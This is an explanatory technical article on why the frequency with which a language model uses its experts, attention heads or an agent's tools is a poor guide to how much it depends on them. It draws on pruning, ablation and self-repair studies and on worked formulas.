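# When usage frequency misleads about which components an AI system depends on

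## What usage and dependence measure

Many AI systems use only some of their parts at a time. A language model may have hundreds of small sub-networks in each layer and send any one word through only a few of them, and an AI agent may have forty tools and call two. Engineers can easily count how often a system uses each part, and may naturally take a high count as a sign that the system needs that part. A component is any part that someone can remove or replace on its own. A usage statistic describes how much a system uses a component while it runs normally. Dependence is how much the system's behaviour changes when someone removes or replaces the component.

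How often an AI agent uses a component can differ greatly from how much it depends on it. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes two cases from the logs of GitHub's own automated agents. One agent, which maintained a glossary, called a tool for searching repositories 342 times in a single run, 58 percent of all its tool calls. Its job was only to scan changes in local files, and GitHub judged the tool completely unnecessary. Another agent had to compile test files, but a one-line mistake in its sandbox rules blocked every attempt, and it looped for 64 turns, reading source code to work out what the compiler would have output. Neither case is a controlled test. GitHub based its judgment of the search tool on the nature of the job and reports no comparison run without the tool.

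### Experts, attention heads and agents

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In an ordinary layer, all tokens pass through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Marin 535B-A23B, an open model that finished pretraining in November 2026, has 384 experts in each of its 48 layers. Its router picks 8 per token, and two additional shared experts process every token (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, 16 of which process each token.

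The router itself is tiny. It holds one vector per expert, multiplies each of them with the token's vector x to get a score, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The output of the layer is then

y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight, the number by which the router scales that output. Experts outside the chosen set contribute nothing, and the model does not compute them.

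Designers scale routing weights differently. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) defines the weights of the chosen experts so that they sum to 1, while Marin's router makes them sum to 2.5. A weight of 0.3 is therefore about average in Marin, where eight experts share the total, but well below average in Mixtral-8×7B, an older model in which two experts share a total of 1. Anyone who compares routing weights across models has to correct for this difference in scale first.

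The router provides two usage statistics. Selection frequency is the share of tokens for which the router picks a given expert. If the router picked all experts equally often, this would be 25 percent for each of Mixtral's eight experts and about 2 percent for each of Marin's 384. Developers usually train routers with a penalty on uneven use, but usage remains highly uneven, as *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes. The second statistic, routing weight, is how strongly the router scales an expert's output once it has picked that expert. Researchers often average this weight over the tokens the expert receives.

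Logging both numbers takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the choices and the weights anyway. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) attached hooks, small pieces of recording code, to every router and ran 500,000 tokens each of encyclopedia text and program code through a model. Kimi K3's published code doesn't need hooks for counting, because it already tallies the tokens that go to each expert. Hugging Face's *Optimize MoE routing counts with torch.bincount* proposes making the tally faster.

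How often an expert is selected depends on the text, so an expert rarely selected on one sample may be among the most selected on another. In the *Training-Free Halving* experiment, the 64 experts selected most often for encyclopedia text and the 64 selected most often for code had only about 16 percent of their members in common, less than the 25 percent expected by chance.

Attention heads need a different kind of number. A head carries information from one position in the text to another. At position t it compares a query vector with a key vector for each token up to and including that position, and turns the resulting scores into weights aₜⱼ that are positive and sum to 1. Its output is

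oₜ = Σ aₜⱼ·vⱼ, summed over those tokens j,

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j, the content that the head can copy from it. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one token, its output is nearly that token's value vector. Attention mass is the total weight that a token, or another source such as a retrieved document, receives across the positions and heads under study. The model computes these weights on every pass, so a researcher can read them off without a second run, although the fastest implementations never store the full table and the researcher may have to switch to a slower one.

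Attention heads have no selection frequency, because a standard transformer runs all of its heads at every position. Each head's attention weights sum to 1 whether or not the head does anything useful. Attention mass therefore describes where a head draws its input from, but people often misread it as a measure of how much the rest of the model uses the head's output.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of a task, decides on an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or a compiler, and reads the result. Larger systems divide the work among subagents or other models, and an orchestrator, which may be a model or an ordinary program, decides which one acts next. In one version of Anthropic's Claude Research agent, Claude Opus 4 was the lead model and coordinated subagents for searching and for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for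 Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

The usage statistic for agents is the call count, the number of times an agent calls a tool or subagent. Developers already log calls for billing and debugging. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for such logs, names separate records for executing a tool and invoking an agent, so developers can get call counts by counting records. An orchestrator that computes probabilities allows a finer measure. For example, *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) adds up the routing mass for each of ten language models in a team.

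### Ablation and the change in loss

To measure how much a system depends on a component, a researcher has to run the system without it, because logs of normal operation contain no such run. Ablation means removing the component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and measuring what changes. In an MoE layer, the simplest ablation sets Eᵢ(x) to zero in the sum above and leaves the other experts and their weights unchanged.

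For language models the usual measure of behaviour is the loss on the next token, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, an audit of routing statistics, define the importance of an expert at a given token as

ΔL = L(without) − L(with).

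Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 with the expert in place and 0.25 without it. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39, so ΔL is 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A ΔL near zero means the prediction at that token hardly depended on the expert, and a negative ΔL means the model predicted better without it.

Engmann and colleagues also record how far the layer's output moves when they remove the expert, which they call the gap norm. Setting one term of the sum to zero shifts the output by exactly that term, so the gap norm equals the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A researcher could calculate it from an ordinary run. ΔL includes the response of the later layers, which may amplify or absorb the shift, and an ordinary run doesn't contain that response.

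Measuring dependence takes far more computation than measuring usage. One pass over a test text gives the selection frequencies of all 18,432 routed experts in Marin (48 layers of 384). Removing each expert on its own takes another 18,432 runs, and testing every pair takes about 170 million. This difference is a large part of why people use selection counts.

A claim about dependence must also state how behaviour is measured, because removing a component can seem serious by one measure and trivial by another. Measured by turns, GitHub's agent depended heavily on its compiler, but GitHub did not measure whether the agent's final report was worse without it. GitHub notes that turns and tokens are signals about the process, not the outcome. Similarly, a language model's average next-token loss can barely change when the model loses a narrow ability, if few tokens in the test text require that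 ability.

### Often present, sufficient, necessary

A high usage statistic shows that a component is often present when the system does its work. The component is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it, or putting it into a certain state, is enough to produce the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour would fail without it. For example, if an agent can find a function in a code base with either a search tool or a shell command, each is sufficient, and neither is necessary as long as the other works. The agent may still choose the search tool nine times out of ten just because it comes first in its list of tools.

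Such cases are a problem for removal tests as well as counts. If several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing one of them changes nothing, and Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who rely on such tests can miss some causes entirely. A small ΔL therefore shows that the model can do without the expert while everything else stays in place, not that the expert was idle.

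Researchers also make the opposite mistake and treat sufficient components as necessary. In activation patching, they overwrite part of a model's internal activity and observe the output. If overwriting a set of components changes the output, they often call that set "the mechanism" of the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that the experiment shows only that intervening on the set is sufficient to change the behaviour. Other pathways may work equally well, so the model may not need this one.

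### Association and intervention

Joshi and colleagues base their argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest level, association, concerns whether A and B occur together in observed data. The next, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The highest, the counterfactual level, concerns whether the output for a particular input would have been different if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

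Selection frequencies, routing weights, attention mass and call counts are measures of association, because they come from observing a system without changing it. Dependence is defined by the effect of changing a component. Inferring that a system needs a component because it uses it often therefore draws a conclusion about intervention from evidence of association, and that step needs further justification.

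Suppose a router sends the standard wording of software licences to expert 12. Licence text is so repetitive that the model predicts it well, so the loss is low whenever expert 12 is active. The text accounts for both the routing and the low loss, so an observer who credits the expert could be wrong, and the model might predict licences equally well without it. In Pearl's notation, the observer knows p(low loss | expert 12 active) but wants p(low loss | do(remove expert 12)), where "do" marks an outside intervention. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the first probability more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the effect of removing the expert.

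It is debatable whether a measurement like ΔL is interventional or counterfactual. Engmann and colleagues describe the step from routing statistics to the effect of an ablation at a given token as one from association to intervention. Joshi and colleagues place necessity for one particular input at the counterfactual level, because such a claim requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. The disagreement matters less for a neural network, because a researcher can run the same input with and without the expert and keep every other weight and every earlier token identical. This is harder with agents. They usually choose their actions partly at random, and a live code repository changes between runs, so an experimenter mostly has to compare averages over many runs.

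Loose wording makes it hard to notice when a claim about usage becomes a claim about dependence. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. They sorted the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors use with varying care, and they attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

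### Who relies on usage numbers

People who compress models rely most openly on usage statistics. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has to keep all of its experts in memory although it uses only a few per token, so deleting experts saves memory. *Higher-order pruning* describes the common method, which is to run a sample of text through the model, collect usage statistics for each expert, turn them into a score and delete the experts with the lowest scores. In the simplest version, frequency pruning, the score is the number of tokens that activate the expert, according to *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026). Another method, REAP, also relies only on observing the model as it runs, but it multiplies the routing weight by the size of the expert's output and averages over the tokens that reach the expert, so a rarely chosen expert can still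 score high.

Researchers have often treated a model's attention weights as an account of which words its answer depended on. Developers of agents use call counts to cut costs. GitHub estimates that a server with 40 tools can add 10 to 15 kilobytes of tool descriptions to every request, and one of its workflows compares the available tools with the log of calls and recommends dropping the unused ones. *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* explains how GitHub used usage statistics and performance data to narrow the coding assistant's built-in tools from about 40 to a core of 13. GitHub kept the remaining tools in groups that the model can open when it needs them, which limits the damage if the statistics were misleading.

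A safety auditor who cannot inspect thousands of experts or every tool available to an agent has the same usage logs, and would naturally start with the most frequently used components. The auditor's mistakes are harder to discover than the engineer's. An engineer who deletes an expert the model needed will see the loss on a benchmark that exercises it, but an auditor who skips a rarely used component will see nothing wrong in the usage log, even if some dangerous behaviour depends on that component.

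## Why a heavily used component may matter little and a rarely used one a lot

How much a model depends on an expert is the product of two quantities, and a selection count measures only one of them. Suppose a test text has T tokens and the router selects expert i on n of them. On the remaining tokens the layer computes the same output with or without the expert, so removing it does no harm there. The average harm over the whole text is therefore

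Dᵢ = (1/T)·Σ ΔL = (n/T) × (1/n)·Σ ΔL = pᵢ × cᵢ,

where both sums run over the n tokens that use the expert. The factor pᵢ = n/T is the selection frequency. The factor cᵢ is the harm per use, the average rise in loss on a token when the expert it would have used is missing. This assumes that the harm stays on the token that used the expert. If it spreads to later tokens, c has to include that harm as well.

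The same product applies to an agent's tools, where p is the number of calls per task and c is the harm from each missing call. Attention heads all run on every token, so p is always 1 and only c determines how much the system depends on each head.

In an invented example, the router sends 40 percent of tokens to expert A and 0.1 percent to expert B. Removing A raises the loss on each of its tokens by 0.01 nats, and removing B raises the loss on each of its tokens by 6 nats. D is then 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 nats for A and 0.001 × 6 = 0.006 nats for B, so the model depends more on B although it uses B 400 times less often. A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 1 percent, say from 0.500 to 0.495, while a rise of 6 nats divides it by about 400.

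Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the closest published form of this product in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*. They measure how far the layer's output moves when an expert is deleted and the router picks a replacement, then add up these shifts over all the tokens the router sends to that expert. Simulating every deletion takes a lot of compute, so they approximate each shift by the routing weight times the length of the expert's output. This splits the total shift into how often the router picks the expert, how heavily it weights it and how large the expert's output is. In four models, the approximation and the exact calculation usually agreed on about 95 percent of the experts to delete, and on more than 85 percent in the worst case. Like the gap norm, both versions leave out what later layers do with the shift.

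### When a ranking by usage works

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log D = log p + log c. Let σ_p and σ_c be the standard deviations of log p and log c across components. If p and c are unrelated, the variance of log D is σ_p² + σ_c², and its covariance with log p is σ_p². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(log p, log D) = σ_p / √(σ_p² + σ_c²).

When σ_p = 1 and σ_c = 0.3, the correlation is 0.96, so ranking components by usage gives almost the same order as ranking them by dependence. When the two values are swapped, the correlation falls to 0.29. These spreads are in natural logarithms, so a spread of 1 means that components typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7, and a spread of 0.3 means a factor of 1.35. Usage accounts for 92 percent of the variation in log D in the first case and 8 percent in the second, calculated by squaring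 the correlation.

In practice p and c may be related. If the busiest experts also contribute the most per token, usage is a better guide than the formula suggests. If rarely used experts handle difficult, specialised text, harm per use falls as usage rises, and ranking by usage can even tend to put less important experts above more important ones. For example, with σ_p = 0.3, σ_c = 1 and a correlation of −0.5 between log p and log c, the correlation between log p and log D is about −0.2. The formula applies only to components whose removal does harm, because log c is undefined when c is zero or negative.

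### Load balancing

Developers of MoE models deliberately make σ_p small. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, without some correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get more training updates and soon dominate the layer. Uneven use also slows the model down, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the idle chips have to wait for the busy ones.

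The usual remedy is load balancing, a term that developers add to the training loss to push the router towards equal use. Its common form is

L_balance = M·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ, summed over the M experts in a layer,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to it. With four experts and one choice per token, the term equals 1 if the router spreads the tokens evenly and 4 if it confidently sends all of them to the same expert. The count fᵢ has no gradient, so training works through Pᵢ and lowers the router's probabilities for busy experts. Nothing in the formula measures how much an expert helps the model predict.

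*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that brought sparse expert layers into modern language models, compares models with the same architecture and 256 experts, trained with and without terms that balance the load across experts. Without them, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, and the coefficient of variation of the load (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 3.01. With two balancing terms at moderate strength, those figures fell to 1.14 and 0.05. Prediction also improved, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) falling from 39.8 to 35.6.

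Newer models often balance the load across experts differently. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a method that adds a number to each expert's score before the router picks. Training raises this number for experts with too few tokens and lowers it for experts with too many. An expert can then be picked partly because it recently received too few tokens, which makes its selection count an even less reliable sign of merit. The method also avoids a drawback of the usual balancing penalty, which, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), can harm the main task when it works against specialisation.

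Finished models use their experts much less evenly than the 2017 experiment would suggest. In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) counted how often three open models selected each expert on ten datasets. The busiest quarter of the experts in a layer received 53 percent of the selections in OLMoE, 43 percent in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 37 percent in Qwen1.5-MoE. More than a quarter of OLMoE's experts received less than half of an equal share, although the developers' report, *OLMoE* (2024), says the balancing term forces the model to use all experts approximately equally.

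These measurements give a rough idea of how informative selection frequency can be. If selection frequencies follow a lognormal distribution, a coefficient of variation CV corresponds to σ_p = √ln(1 + CV²). The last column of the table applies the correlation formula, assuming that the spread in harm per use, σ_c, is 1. A smaller spread would make usage a better guide in every row.

| Model | CV of expert use | σ_p | Correlation of log p with log D if σ_c = 1 |
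|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 model, no balancing | 3.01 | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| OLMoE | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 2017 model, two balancing terms | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Much of the remaining unevenness depends on the kind of text. Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of computing the balancing term. Many training programs compute it over a handful of text sequences at a time, so if those sequences are all code, the router has to spread code evenly over all experts. Computing it over a large, mixed batch lets one expert specialise in code and another in literature, as long as the totals come out even. Models trained with the large batch clearly used some experts more than others within each subject, and some experts took more than 20 percent of the tokens in mathematical text. With the small batch, no expert exceeded 15 percent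 in any subject they examined. The large batch also produced better models. A selection count on a single kind of text can therefore be informative about that text even if the same count over the whole training mix would be nearly flat. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) likewise found uneven use in a balanced DeepSeek model on school mathematics problems.

Balancing may also affect harm per use. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that balancing sends tokens to experts that do not suit them, so different experts learn from similar tokens and become more alike. Adding two training terms that favour distinct experts and decisive routing reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45 percent. They focus mainly on fine-tuning for narrow tasks, and *OLMoE* reports that balancing lowered both training and validation loss in pretraining.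 If Guo and colleagues are right, though, balancing makes usage less informative in another way, because similar experts can replace each other.

### Substitutes

Suppose that removing either of two experts alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 2 nats. Measuring the experts one at a time gives c = 0 for each, however often the model uses them, even though it needs at least one of them. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which components could be added, would assign 1 nat to each.

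If a developer deletes an expert along with its entry in the router, the expert with the next-highest score replaces it. Engmann and colleagues removed experts from OLMoE without replacing them and still found a lot of redundancy. Working on one layer at a time, they removed up to seven of the eight experts active on a token. In the five layers they tested between layer 0 and layer 9, removing seven experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average. At the last layer, the average rise was 0.431 nats, but the loss rose by less than 0.02 nats for half of the tokens and by more than 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5 percent.

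*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a similar result for single experts linked to a concept, such as religion or clock times. On 64 prompts per concept, removing an expert that the model had selected by itself did not reliably weaken the concept more than removing a matched control expert. The paper suggests that the model may compensate for one missing expert. Another possible explanation for clock times is that the model already gave the concept's words a probability of 99.98 percent, so a moderate weakening would hardly have shown.

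Model compression methods increasingly account for such interactions. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning*, the pruning method recalculates each expert's value based on which others it keeps, so an expert loses value if a near-duplicate stays. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* scores pairs of experts and finds that the pair terms average a third the size of the single-expert terms. Its pair score multiplies the sizes of two experts' weighted outputs on the tokens both process, ignoring the directions of those outputs. A high score therefore shows that two experts are often strongly active together, but not whether they duplicate or complement each other.

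### Effects after the moment of use

An expert changes a token's vector, which later layers use to process both that token and later ones. Removing the expert may therefore cause harm far from the token on which the router selected it. Engmann and colleagues measured the loss only on the prediction made at that token, so their c leaves out any harm to predictions at later tokens. When a model generates text, a single wrong token can also change everything it writes afterwards.

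Removing one expert changes the inputs to the routers in all later layers and can change which experts they select. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) argues that most pruning scores treat each layer separately even though routing choices are correlated across layers. It models routing as a Markov chain, a process that moves from one expert to the next with fixed probabilities, and scores each expert by its long-run share of visits. This score accounts for the paths between experts, but it is still based on observed routing and does not measure what happens when an expert is missing.

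In agents, the gap between how often a component is used and how much it matters can be much larger. Suppose an agent opens the task description once and then makes 60 calls to edit and test code. The file reader ranks last by call count, but without that one call the agent would not know what to build. The harm per use from removing the file reader therefore includes the value of all the work that followed.

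### Habit and position

A system may choose a component for reasons that have little to do with the input. Choices like the needless searches made by GitHub's glossary agent raise p without raising c.

Routers may behave similarly. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) finds that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. The Gini coefficient of expert contributions was above 0.88 in every model examined, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one expert contributes almost everything. In Qwen3, the sets of most-used experts for different subjects had an average Jaccard index of 0.87 (the number of experts two sets share divided by the number of distinct experts across both).

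Manzoni found nearly the opposite in OLMoE, where the busiest experts for one set of programming problems and for encyclopedia text had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.13. The two works examined different models and divided text differently, and one weighed experts' contributions while the other counted selections, so both findings may be correct for their own cases. Even where a committee exists, its constant presence doesn't show whether the model depends on it. Its members might do basic work that every text requires, so that removing them would be disastrous, or the router might select them often without much benefit.

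### Standby components

Some components are rarely used because the situations that call for them are rare. An agent might need its tool for restoring backups in only one task out of a thousand, but could lose a customer's data in that task if the tool is missing. A component may also be rarely used because it is a substitute for another, in which case its usage is low only while the main component works.

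Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, designed REAP with rare specialists in mind. They warn that averaging an expert's contribution over all tokens risks deleting experts that are "rarely activated but contribute significantly" when the router selects them. REAP instead averages over only the tokens that reach the expert, so it estimates c in the identity and drops p.

Average harm depends on the selection frequency p, so dropping p would be a mistake if the test text matched the text the model will later process. Dropping it helps when the two texts differ. Suppose that 2 percent of a sample is code, and that the router selects an expert on 10 percent of code tokens and never on other tokens. The expert's selection frequency is 0.2 percent in the sample but 10 percent for a user who works only with code, while its harm per use on code is the same in both cases.

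Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, choosing those that the router selected least often on general web text. The pruned model scored 0.732 on multiple-choice questions, against 0.737 for the full model, but its score on a coding benchmark fell from 0.871 to 0.000. When they instead ranked the experts by the average strength of their output on the tokens that reached them, ignoring frequency, the coding score was 0.868. Experts that the model rarely used on web text were evidently essential for code. Pruning by output strength did not work for OLMoE, however, where the coding score fell from 0.341 to 0.009.

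### Where usage is a good guide

Usage predicts dependence well if removing any component does similar harm per use, few components have substitutes, and the sample resembles the text or tasks that matter. When Liu and colleagues counted selections on programming text instead of web text, deleting the least-used quarter of Qwen3's experts lowered its coding score only from 0.871 to 0.862. Lasby and colleagues got a similar result with an earlier Qwen3 model of the same size. With a quarter of the experts removed, its average coding score was 0.553 under frequency pruning and 0.551 under REAP, compared with 0.558 for the full model. *FN-Prune* (2026) proposes a different score but acknowledges that selection frequency predicts the damage well enough for quality to decline smoothly when developers keep a moderate share of the experts.

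Usage information is also much better than none. Manzoni fine-tuned only the busiest quarter of the experts in each layer and came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy from fine-tuning all of them, while fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen experts did about 2.5 points worse. This experiment tests where a model can usefully learn, which is related to what it depends on but not the same. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026), disabling half of the experts in the Granite-3B model gave a perplexity of 113 when the experts were chosen using recorded activations, and between 11,428 and 93,759 for three random choices. The difference is at least 4.6 nats per token, although a perplexity of 113 is still poor.

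The identity helps explain why frequency pruning often works for small cuts. If harm per use has a ceiling, an expert's total effect is at most that ceiling times p, so an expert with a tiny p on representative text is fairly safe to delete. Deeper cuts reach experts with similar selection frequencies, where differences in c decide the outcome, and they also remove experts that could have substituted for one another. In the Qwen3 model that Lasby and colleagues tested, frequency pruning fell behind REAP once half of the experts were gone, with a coding score of 0.452 against 0.541. In the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the coding score after the same cut was 0.010 with frequency pruning and 0.619 with REAP. Even a modest cut can do damage. In Kimi-K2, which has 384 experts per layer, removing the least-used quarter lowered the coding score from 0.631 to 0.284, while removing a quarter with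 REAP left it at 0.640.

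## What removing a component shows and what it leaves out

Researchers check usage statistics against ablation, so a misleading ablation can make a usage statistic look better or worse than it is. An ablation's result depends on what replaces the removed component, which behaviour the researcher measures, and how the rest of the system responds.

### What replaces the missing component

A transformer adds the output of every attention head and feed-forward block to a running vector, so removing a component means replacing its output with another. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros, which Engmann and colleagues used for experts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) lists several alternatives. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that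 gives the lowest loss, so it can't raise the loss more than zeros or a fixed average would on the data used to choose that constant.

Suppose a head always writes a value near 5 in some direction, varying between 4.9 and 5.1 with the text. Replacing its output with the average removes only the variation, which is all the information the head carries about the text. Replacing it with zeros also removes the constant 5, which was present throughout training, so the loss may jump even if the variation was useless. Resampling, which substitutes the head's output on a different text, keeps the value near 5 but inserts information about that other text, which can make the model's predictions worse.

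Zeros can also push a model towards a particular answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true, pairing each statement with a version of opposite truth value that differed only in the asserted fact. They placed every value v that could replace a neuron's activation on a scale,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. At λ = 1 the neuron is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

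In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 2. When the input is the true statement, Δ = −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, so the neuron pushes towards "false" more strongly than it would on the false statement. When the input is the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2, which strengthens the correct answer. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced dataset gives a λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 for an individual pair.

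### Needed for one task or for every task

Li and Subramani tested whether the components a model needs for one task are specific to that task. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives an object, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all attention heads and feed-forward blocks with a gradient-based method and kept the top 10 percent. The components that appeared in at least half of these lists formed the task's circuit, the set of components supposedly responsible for the behaviour. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

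For most tasks, removing the circuit did far more damage than removing a random set of the same size. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of the other five tasks. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. By this test, the models needed largely the same components for adding numbers and for answering science questions.

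The choice of replacement made little difference here. When Li and Subramani used average outputs instead of zeros, the drops in accuracy under the two replacements correlated at 0.90 to 0.97, and the 0.7-point difference became 1.6 points. This agreement is for accuracy, a coarse measure, across whole groups of components. Zeros and averages could still give different results for a single head on a single text, and the problem that Ahmad and colleagues describe could arise there.

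The size of the groups explains some of the overlap between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10 percent of components for one example included an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks, depending on the task. Removing nearly all of them would probably make the model fail at any task. When the researchers built circuits from individual neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit did. But a typical neuron circuit covered only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for any one example, while circuits of whole components covered 78 to 89 percent of the components that mattered.

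In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. The heads appeared to have general-purpose roles. Removing a component can therefore disrupt every task even if the model doesn't produce any particular behaviour there. Addition was a partial exception. In comparisons between pairs of circuits, removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95 percent of the models' accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

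In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the components that help a model predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. The feed-forward block in the first layer ranked first or joint first in all four models they examined. That block processes every token early on, so it might rank just as high for a task unrelated to animacy. Removing it and measuring performance on such tasks would help show whether its role is specific to animacy.

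### Self-repair

Removal can also make an important component look unimportant, because the rest of the network may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Performance is measured by how far the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the other name, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced the model's ability to complete these sentences to a small set of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output.

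Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed these three name-mover heads and found that the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, which lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution to the right answer. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This brought the total drop to about 0.85, three times the drop from removing the name movers alone.

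In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Researchers have since studied how the compensation happens and whether it also occurs in larger models.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair as the difference between the direct contribution a model loses when heads are removed and the resulting harm to its output. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. With a weaker signal for that name, they lowered its score less. Rescaling at the end of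 the network accounted for the rest.

The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. For a loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while Pythia-12B, trained on the same data, still lost about 0.38 logits at the output. The larger model did compensate, since preventing selected heads from adjusting in a separate test raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. A head that seems dispensable in a small model may therefore matter more in a larger one. These results come from one type of sentence, and current frontier models are much larger than 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much they repair.

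Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair comes from components that were already active in the intact model, not from emergency parts that switch on. They gradually weakened the neurons that carried the true-or-false verdict and measured how 81 later components responded. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened. Of these, 52 were already opposing the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removed their opposition. Gong and colleagues' experiments partly fit this account, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small were already helping the right answer before anyone removed the name movers. But the linear pattern held for only seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in that model.

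Self-repair is less of a problem when we want to know whether the system can work without a component than when we want to know how much the component normally contributes.

### Removing components alone and together

Most ablation studies use leave-one-out, which removes one component and keeps all the others. Let v(S) be the system's performance when only the components in the set S are present, and let N be the full set of n components. The leave-one-out value of component i is

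LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages a component's contribution over all orders of assembly:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that do not contain i, where |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

In the earlier example of two substitute experts, A and B, v is 0 when at least one is present and −2 when neither is, so both leave-one-out values are 0. Whichever expert comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and together these values account for the full loss of 2.

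Shapley values do not show a different distinction. If A and B work only together, removing either one causes a harm of 2, and each again has a Shapley value of 1. The cases differ in their interaction, which is the harm from removing both components minus the sum of the harms from removing each one separately.

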